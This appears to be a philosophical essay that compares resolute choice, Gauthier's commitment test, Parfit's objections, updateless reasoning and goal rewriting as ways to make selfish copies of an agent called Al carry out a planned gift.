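*99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample* (Yudkowsky, 2016) discusses a larger tournament with 99 cooperators and one causal decision theorist. Suppose they all play one another for the payoffs in the first version. Each cooperator gets 98 × 2 = 196, and the causal decision theorist gets 99 × 3 = 297. The cooperators still have no reason to defect, because they would all defect together and get only 99 each.

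Yudkowsky offers two replies on behalf of the cooperators. First, a newcomer that used a slightly different version of the cooperators' theory, and knew that its choice wasn't tied to theirs, would do as well as the causal decision theorist, so the advantage doesn't come from causal decision theory itself. Second, the tournament isn't equally fair to everyone, because a cooperator who defects makes 98 others defect too. Yudkowsky still accepts that the tournament seems a natural or realistic situation in which a causal decision theorist could earn more.

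In these games, a selfish cooperator that recognises a causal decision theorist will protect itself by defecting. But an agent that cares about the total will keep giving to a selfish copy even after recognising it, because the gift still raises the total.

Al could avoid this by writing a goal that counts only the copies who share it. When a generous copy recognised a selfish one, both would keep, and Al would value the result at 1 instead of 1.5. That is a loss if the selfish copy can't change. If he can change and prove it, he has a selfish reason to adopt the new goal, because he gets 1 unit while he stays selfish and 2 once he adopts it. A causal decision theorist would refuse Armstrong's brand because nobody else would respond to it, but he would accept this goal because accepting it causes the other copy to give.

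## Does resolute choice make the rewrite unnecessary?

A contract or a bond changes what a copy stands to gain, and a new goal changes what he cares about. More simply, Al might hope that the copy with the choice will hand over the 2 units because that was the plan. *Resolute choice* means carrying out an earlier plan because one adopted it, even if one would now choose otherwise. If Al could count on his copies to choose resolutely, he could leave them selfish.

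### Plans that suit both selves

Edward McClennen's *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990) contrasts resolute agents with myopic and sophisticated ones. A myopic Al would plan for the gift without checking whether his copy will make it, and the copy would keep the 1 unit. A sophisticated Al would predict this, so he would either drop the plan or spend resources to enforce it. A resolute Al would plan for the gift, and his copy would make it.

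McClennen defends resolute choice on practical grounds. A sophisticated agent will sometimes pay an entrepreneur to manage his choices, even though he could do better in every outcome by managing them himself for free. McClennen also considers the objection that people can make resolutions but can't carry them out, so those who try to be resolute end up acting like myopic agents.

McClennen did not have copies in mind. In *Connections*, a later chapter of the same book, he describes resolute choice as the solution to a very specific problem faced by agents whose way of evaluating options doesn't fit expected utility theory. Such an agent may start a plan and want to abandon it halfway, but he is still one person and receives any gains from sticking to it. Al's plan breaks down for a different reason, which is that "me" covers fewer people after the fork than before. However, McClennen later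 suggested in *Rethinking rational cooperation* that similar reasoning might allow separate people to coordinate without an enforcement system, which always uses scarce resources.

In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, Adrian Piper uses the example of Irene to explain why McClennen thinks the later self would comply with the earlier self's plan. Irene wants to diet but knows that she will want to give up when the time comes. She could have her dentist wire her jaw shut, but both beforehand and at the time, she would rather stick to the diet than have her jaw wired. McClennen thinks this gives her later self an incentive to respect the plan.

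Al is in a similar position if he can hire a machine that takes the 1 unit from the copy who has the choice, gives the other man 2, and causes that copy discomfort worth 0.2. Al would value this at 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × 2 = 0.9. The table gives Piper's figures for Irene and the corresponding ones for Al.

| Who is judging | Plan carried out | Device used instead | Plan abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
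| Irene beforehand | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Irene at the time | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Al beforehand | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| The copy with the choice | 0 | −0.2 | 1 |

All four prefer the plan to the device. But by the time the copy chooses, Al has either used the machine or not. If he hasn't, the copy's options are worth 0 and 1. Piper suggests that gratitude and relief can be powerful incentives, but the copy can be grateful that it escaped the machine and still keep the unit.

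The incentive also depends on Al having a machine he would otherwise use. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, a chapter of Piper's book, McClennen wants a plan that an agent can defend both when making it and when carrying it out. Without a machine, the copy's only alternative to the plan is to keep the unit, which is better for him. So even if the incentive works, McClennen's argument helps Al only if he already has a machine, by saving him the cost of using it.

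### Gauthier's test

In *Assure and Threaten*, David Gauthier (1994) gives an exact test of when an agent should stand by an earlier commitment. He begins with two neighbouring farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Both would do better by harvesting together. But the farmer whose crops ripen first is about to retire to Florida, so once his own harvest is in, he will gain nothing by returning his neighbour's help. The neighbour can see this and won't help him.

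In Gauthier's figures for a later version of the story, harvesting alone is worth 5 to the farmer, exchanging help is worth 8, and accepting help without returning it is worth 10. A farmer who always does what will be best for him from then on gets 5. He is a poor liar, so he could get 8 only by sincerely promising to help, and he can't sincerely promise what he expects to have good reason not to do. Gauthier concludes that we should judge a way of deliberating by its whole effect on how well one's life goes, including the choices it makes possible. By that standard, keeping such promises is rational, because a farmer who keeps them gets 8.

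Gauthier thinks an agent should honour a commitment if the best he can do while honouring it is at least as good for him as the best he could have done had he never made it. Otherwise the commitment was foolish, and he should do whatever is best for him now. Suppose someone offers $100 for an object that the owner would have sold for $50. He should still pay the $100, provided the object is worth that much to him, because he is better off than if he had made no offer. But someone who promises to meet a friend come what may, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview, should break the promise if the friend won't much mind.

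| Version of the choice | Copy's result if he keeps to a plan of giving | Copy's result if there had been no plan | By Gauthier's test, should he give? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| A coin decides who chooses | 0 | 1 | No |
| The chooser already knows | 0 | 1 | No |

When both men have a choice, Gauthier's test supports giving in more cases than the copies' resemblance does. An evidential decision theorist who has already seen the other man give will keep his own unit and get 3. By Gauthier's test, he should give and get 2, because he would have got only 1 without the plan.

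The one-way transfer fails the test. The man with the choice gets 0 if he carries out the plan and would have had 1 if Al had never made the plan, so he may ignore it. On Gauthier's account, a rational agent also can't intend to do something he expects to have no reason to do. If Al expects his copy to reason as Gauthier recommends, he can't sincerely adopt the plan.

### Can the copy count the predecessor's gain?

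The plan succeeds by Al's own standard because it is worth 1 to him, while having no plan is worth 0.5. A defender of resolute choice might say this is the right comparison, since Al made the plan.

Gauthier once held a view that would have supported this defence. On that view, an agent carries out a commitment if it was reasonable given what he knew when he made it, even if it has turned out badly. Al's copy would therefore agree that Al had good reason to plan for the gift, and would give it.

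Gauthier gave up this view in *Assure and Threaten*. He imagines that exchanging help is worth 8 to the farmer with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2, for an average of 6.4, compared with 5 for harvesting alone. The promise looks worthwhile in advance, but an unlucky farmer who keeps it ends up with 0. Gauthier had come to think that someone who keeps such a commitment ignores his new knowledge that it has made his life worse. He accepts that, as a result, rational people can't make some promises that would have benefited them on average.

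Al's defender can reply that the unlucky farmer discovers his promise was a mistake, whereas Al's plan goes exactly as he expected. Al knew that one man would get nothing and the other would get 2, and the copy learns only which man he is. This is a good reply to the complaint about new knowledge. But Gauthier also requires a person's reasons to serve his aim as judged when he acts, and a selfish copy's aim is that his own life should go well.

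That aim could be wider. Gauthier says his argument doesn't require people's concerns to be about themselves, and MacIntosh (2022) explains that for Gauthier a person's life goes best when he attains the ends he desires, whether or not these include his own welfare. If the copy's ends include the other man's pleasure as much as his own, the plan passes the test by 1 to 0.5. But then giving is already the best thing he can do by his own standard, so he needs no resolve to do it. The defender can therefore count Al's gain only by supposing that the copy shares Al's concern for both men, in which case the copy isn't selfish.

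Gauthier's discussion of policies is more helpful. A firm may be right to take a loss to punish a rival's price cut if it gains overall from a policy of retaliating. Suppose the two copies face a hundred choices between keeping 1 unit and giving the other copy 2, and each makes fifty of them. If they share a policy of giving, each ends up with 100 units, compared with 50 if both always keep, so each has reason to give even on occasions when he gets nothing back. But if one copy makes all the choices, he ends up with nothing under the policy and 100 units without it, so the policy fails for the same reason as the single gift.

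A copy could also have benefited from the plan before he existed separately. Gauthier discusses Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which someone will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you sincerely intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day, and you get the money whether or not you drink it. Gauthier thinks you should drink it, because you will still be better off than if you had never formed the intention. Suppose a donor gives Al 3 units of pleasure in the evening if he sincerely intends the copy with the choice to be generous. That copy has 3 + 0 = 3 units if he carries out the plan and would have had 0 + 1 = 1 without it, so by Gauthier's test he should be generous. But this assumes that Al's pleasant evening belongs to the copy's life. On the bodily view of identity, the duplicate had no such evening, so if he is the one with the choice, he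 still compares 0 with 1 and keeps.

### Rational to become, irrational to act on

Gauthier's paper is largely an argument with an unnamed objector who thinks that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. A footnote suggests that the objector might be Derek Parfit and cites *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit did hold this view later. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), he argues that even if it is in our interests to have a disposition, and rational to give it to ourselves, it may be irrational to act on it.

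In Parfit's example, a robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a while, so the robber sees that threats are useless. Taking the drug is rational, but while it lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The robber already knows what the drug does, so burning them achieves nothing. Parfit finds it hard to believe that burning them could be rational merely because it results from a useful disposition.

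Parfit also doubts that past benefits can justify a disposition that has become harmful. He imagines sharing a desert island with someone who makes threats and means them, and learning to ignore threats in order to stay free. This disposition once saved his life. Then, just after a rescue party lands, the other person threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit hands over a coconut. If a person should act on any disposition that has made his life better overall, Parfit should refuse and die. He thinks a more plausible version of Gauthier's view would require the disposition to be in the person's interests when he acts.

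By that standard, the copy who enjoyed the donor's 3 units through Al would have no reason to give, because the evening is over and his generosity now only loses him 1 unit. The standard also raises a problem for ordinary promises, as Parfit observes, because being trustworthy may help someone while he negotiates an agreement but hurt him when he has to keep it.

Gauthier answers such objections by arguing that a theory of rationality should not defeat its own purpose. If people do better by being willing to drink the toxin, he thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". Parfit replies that under the self-interest theory, people should also acquire useful dispositions, but acting on them need not be rational. He also reports Shelly Kagan's objection to an early version of Gauthier's argument. That version started from the self-interest theory and concluded that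 people should replace it with Gauthier's theory. Kagan objected that the two theories are incompatible, so if the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's must be false. If the self-interest theory is false, its implication that people should believe Gauthier's theory is no evidence for Gauthier's theory.

On Parfit's view, Al can sensibly arrange for his copy to be generous even if the copy's gift is irrational. A rewrite would achieve this, and perhaps so would a firm but mistaken belief that rational people always carry out their plans. On the self-interest theory, the gift is irrational either way, because it makes the giver worse off. But if being rational means doing what best achieves one's aims, the rewritten copy is rational, because he wants the other man to have the 2 units. A copy who is still selfish and gives because of the plan is irrational by both standards.

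### What an updateless copy does

An updateless copy follows the policy that looked best before the fork, without checking whether the plan has made him better off. So he gives if Al was evenly concerned. He would give even if Al had gone to bed without making a plan, because he can work out the best policy himself.

He can only do this if he has a way to rank policies. Updateless decision theory needs a single ranking of whole worlds for all the copies, which a selfish goal doesn't supply. Wei Dai remarks that the theory "solves" the instability of selfish goals by implicitly assuming that the agent doesn't have them. Before Al can use the theory, he has to replace "me" with something that doesn't vary between copies, such as half the pleasure of each man. If his copies then choose by that formula, they have a copy-inclusive goal. The updateless answer therefore makes a separate rewrite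 unnecessary only because Al has already made the replacement.

In a discussion with Wei Dai, participants disagreed about what the dispute between decision theories is about. One thought it was mostly a matter of definition, with followers of updateless and related theories valuing all their copies equally and causal decision theorists valuing only the copy they find themselves to be. Another objected that a decision theory doesn't specify what an agent values. In a prisoner's dilemma between twins, an agent can care only about going free and still cooperate, because his twin will do the same. The first participant answered that he meant cases in which one copy makes itself worse off to benefit the others, which is what happens in a one-way transfer.

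Wei Dai agreed that different values explain much of the disagreement but denied that the dispute is only about a definition. People do seem to have selfish goals, and telling them to use causal decision theory isn't enough. Wei Dai argued that as soon as they could modify themselves, they would have an incentive to stop using it and to stop being selfish.

A commenter replied that unselfish goals aren't stable either if the agent updates on what it observes. In counterfactual mugging, for example, the predictor takes 1 unit from Al's copies on tails if they agree to pay, and on heads gives them 10 if it expects that they would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 1 = 4.5 units in total. After tails, paying only loses 1. So copies who care about each other as much as themselves will still refuse if they judge by what they now know, although before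 the toss they would have wanted to be copies who pay.

| Copy | One-way transfer | Counterfactual mugging, after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, updates on what he learns | Keeps | Refuses |
| Copy-inclusive, updates on what he learns | Gives | Refuses |
| Copy-inclusive, updateless | Gives | Pays |

A predecessor who expected both kinds of case would want to change his copies' decision rule as well as their goals, so the commenter is right that new goals don't guarantee stability. But rewriting the goals is enough in Wei Dai's copying example, because no coin has been tossed and the man who chooses learns nothing that would change a copy-inclusive agent's mind.

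### Why not simply give?

Anthony DiGiovanni rejects the idea that an agent owes anything to its earlier plans. He draws on Brian Hedden's 2015 work on *time-slice rationality*, which treats an agent at two different times as two separate decision-makers. What is rational for the later self depends on the earlier self only as it might depend on anyone else it needs to coordinate with. If the earlier self can bind the later one, doing so may well be rational. But merely intending that the later self will do something doesn't bind or oblige it to do that, any more than one person's support for a social norm obliges others to follow it.

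DiGiovanni's main example is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Once the agent sees the million, leaving the $1,000 can't make the million any more likely to be there. Defenders of the updateless view say that the agent is choosing a policy, and that leaving the $1,000 is the best policy. DiGiovanni answers that it is best only from the viewpoint of someone who doesn't know what is in the boxes, and the agent does know.

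The objection is even stronger against a selfish copy. In DiGiovanni's example, both selves want money and differ only in what they know, so a critic can at least say that an agent who takes the $1,000 does worse by values both selves share. After a fork, Al and the copy with the choice have different values, so keeping loses 0.5 by Al's standard but gains 1 by the copy's.

Joe Carlsmith argues the opposite, using Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver offers to rescue a man stranded in the desert only if the man will pay on reaching the city, and the driver can tell whether he will. Carlsmith says he would be willing to set up something like a bomb that would blow off his arm if he didn't pay. But he asks, "why not skip all this expensive faff with the bomb" and just pay? Gauthier similarly argues that if it is worth spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth to deliver the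 toxin in the morning, it must be better simply to make up your mind to drink it.

DiGiovanni replies with an analogy. Suppose your mother, who cares about your survival as much as you do, meets you and the driver after you have reached the city. The driver is frail and can't hurt anyone, but demands that she burn $5. She has no reason to burn it, because you are already safe. DiGiovanni thinks the hitchhiker is in the same position after arriving in the city.

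Carlsmith's question has some force for the hitchhiker, who is alive because he is the kind of person who pays. But the copy with the choice didn't get his unit because anyone expected him to give it away. If Al had the machine described above, he would have used it, and the copy would have lost 0.2. Al could therefore reasonably ask, "Why not simply give?", since he would like his copies to be generous without losing the 0.2. But without a machine, the copy keeps the 0.2 whether or not he gives, and giving loses him 1 unit, so a selfish copy has no reason to accept the question as an argument for giving.

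DiGiovanni mentions that people often manage to commit their later selves in ordinary life. Someone who promises to keep a friend's secret will usually keep it even when he could get away with telling it, because his conscience makes him not want to tell. Such a promise works by changing what the later self wants. If Al's resolution worked the same way, it would be a small rewrite.

### Is it the copy's fault that nobody bound him?

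A supporter of causal decision theory might say that nothing is wrong with the copy's reasoning, and that Al's only problem is that he couldn't bind the copy. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) examines a general form of this defence, found in work by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. They imagine Satan offering Eve infinitely many pieces of an apple, worth ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. If she accepts infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. Whatever else she does, each extra piece makes her slightly better off, so she accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself, she would take some finite number and stop. They think the story shows that the ability to bind oneself is useful, and is no objection to Eve's reasoning.

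Meacham disagrees. An Eve who can bind herself has more options and so faces a different problem, and we can't defend a theory by saying it would have done well in a different situation. He argues that we can blame Eve's decision rule because other rules could have saved her. He constructs one, *committal decision theory*, under which an agent does what she would have bound herself to do if she had been able to. She doesn't need willpower or an earlier plan. She evaluates each complete strategy using her initial beliefs and desires, and then acts on the best one.

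The rule's answer for Al's copy depends on whose desires it uses. If the copy's initial desires are Al's, giving scores 1 and keeping scores 0.5, so he gives. Meacham also describes a variant that combines the agent's current desires with an estimate of what her initial beliefs might have been. If the copy currently desires pleasure for the man in Al's bed, keeping scores 1 and giving scores 0. If he desires "pleasure for me", and the initial beliefs left open which of the two men he would be, giving scores 1 and keeping scores 0.5. The variant's answer therefore depends on how the copy's selfish goal is stated.

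Meacham's discussion also shows that the fault may lie in the copy's desires rather than its decision rule. He considers whether a good rule should recommend itself, meaning that someone who follows it would want to keep following it. He does not expect this when the person knows that her desires will change. Someone who cares about happiness but will soon care only about money has reason to wish that her later self would act differently, whatever rule that later self follows. A selfish agent who is about to be copied is in the same situation. By the standards he holds the evening before, his copies will choose badly because they will want the wrong things, and rewriting his goals corrects this directly.

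Neither Meacham nor DiGiovanni can easily convince the other's side. If someone asks why the agent should act on her initial beliefs when she now knows better, Meacham answers that the question takes the standard theory for granted. DiGiovanni likewise objects that those who ask the agent to choose a policy from a standpoint she no longer occupies are assuming what is in dispute. A predecessor who wants to be sure of the result has good reason not to let it depend on who is right. The rewritten copy gives in either case, because giving is best by his own present standard.

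### Comparing resolute and rewritten copies

Even if Al's copies would carry out his plans without a rewrite, it isn't obvious that they would differ from rewritten ones. Rabinowicz (1995) describes resolute choice as adapting one's preferences to a plan after choosing it. On that description, a resolute copy has had his goals rewritten, but only as far as the plan requires. If he instead still wants the unit for himself, he and a rewritten copy will both give, but he will be pleased if the offer falls through before he has to choose, while the rewritten copy will be disappointed.

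Resolute copies can also differ from one another. One might carry out only the plans Al actually made, while another might do whatever Al would have planned.

| Situation | Follows Al's actual plan | Does what Al would have planned | Has a copy-inclusive goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice that Al foresaw | Gives | Gives | Gives |
| Choice that Al did not foresee | Keeps | Gives, if he can tell what Al would have wanted | Gives |
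| Copy has forgotten the plan | Keeps | Gives | Gives |
| Copies who never had a predecessor | Keeps | No predecessor to consult | Gives, if his maker gave him the goal |
| His own goal | Selfish | Selfish | Not selfish |

A month after the fork, the man in Al's bed might get an unexpected chance to keep 1 unit or give the duplicate 5. If Al planned only for the choice he knew about, the man can keep the unit without breaking the plan. According to Piper, McClennen leaves room for a broader kind of resolve, in which an agent considers what he would have resolved to do if he had thought about the matter. This covers the new choice, but a selfish copy who has to judge what Al would have resolved has an incentive to read Al's wishes narrowly, or to avoid the offer altogether. The rewritten copy has no such incentive and will look for chances to help.

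The plan might also prove unsuitable, as a fixed bond can. If the gift turns out to be worth very little to the other man, a copy who follows the plan exactly still gives the unit. A copy who does what Al would have planned had he known this keeps it, and so does the rewritten copy.

If a drug erases the copy's memory of the evening, he can't honour a commitment he doesn't know about, so under Gauthier's procedure he would do what was best for himself. Meacham's rule would still work, because it doesn't require an actual commitment, only some idea of what he used to believe and want. A copy with rewritten goals doesn't need to remember why he cares about the other man, but he does need to know that the man is a copy of Al. If he has forgotten the fork, a goal that covers "everyone copied from Al" won't lead him to help somebody he takes for a stranger.

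Copies without a predecessor, like the agents Armstrong's machine creates, are harder for any theory of plans to handle. DiGiovanni complains that people appeal to updateless reasoning in such cases even though no earlier self existed who would have wanted to bind the later one. Meacham suggests that an agent's initial beliefs could be those she ought to have with no evidence, which even a newly made agent could work out. But that wouldn't give her initial desires that include concern for everybody. If the machine made two selfish agents who already knew which of them had the choice, neither would have a past self who cared about both. Nobody could have rewritten their goals either, although whoever built the machine could have given them a copy-inclusive goal from the start.

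A resolute copy is still selfish, because "selfish" describes what he wants, not what he does. This is an advantage if Al values having selfish successors for its own sake, but it also makes the arrangement fragile. Parfit argues that it would be irrational for someone to keep a disposition that has become harmful to him if he could lose it. Suppose the copy with the choice finds a pill that would remove his resolve. He gains 1 unit if he takes it and keeps the unit, so he will refuse the pill only if his resolve also covers pills. The rewritten copy will refuse it without a special rule, because he doesn't want the other man to lose the 2 units.
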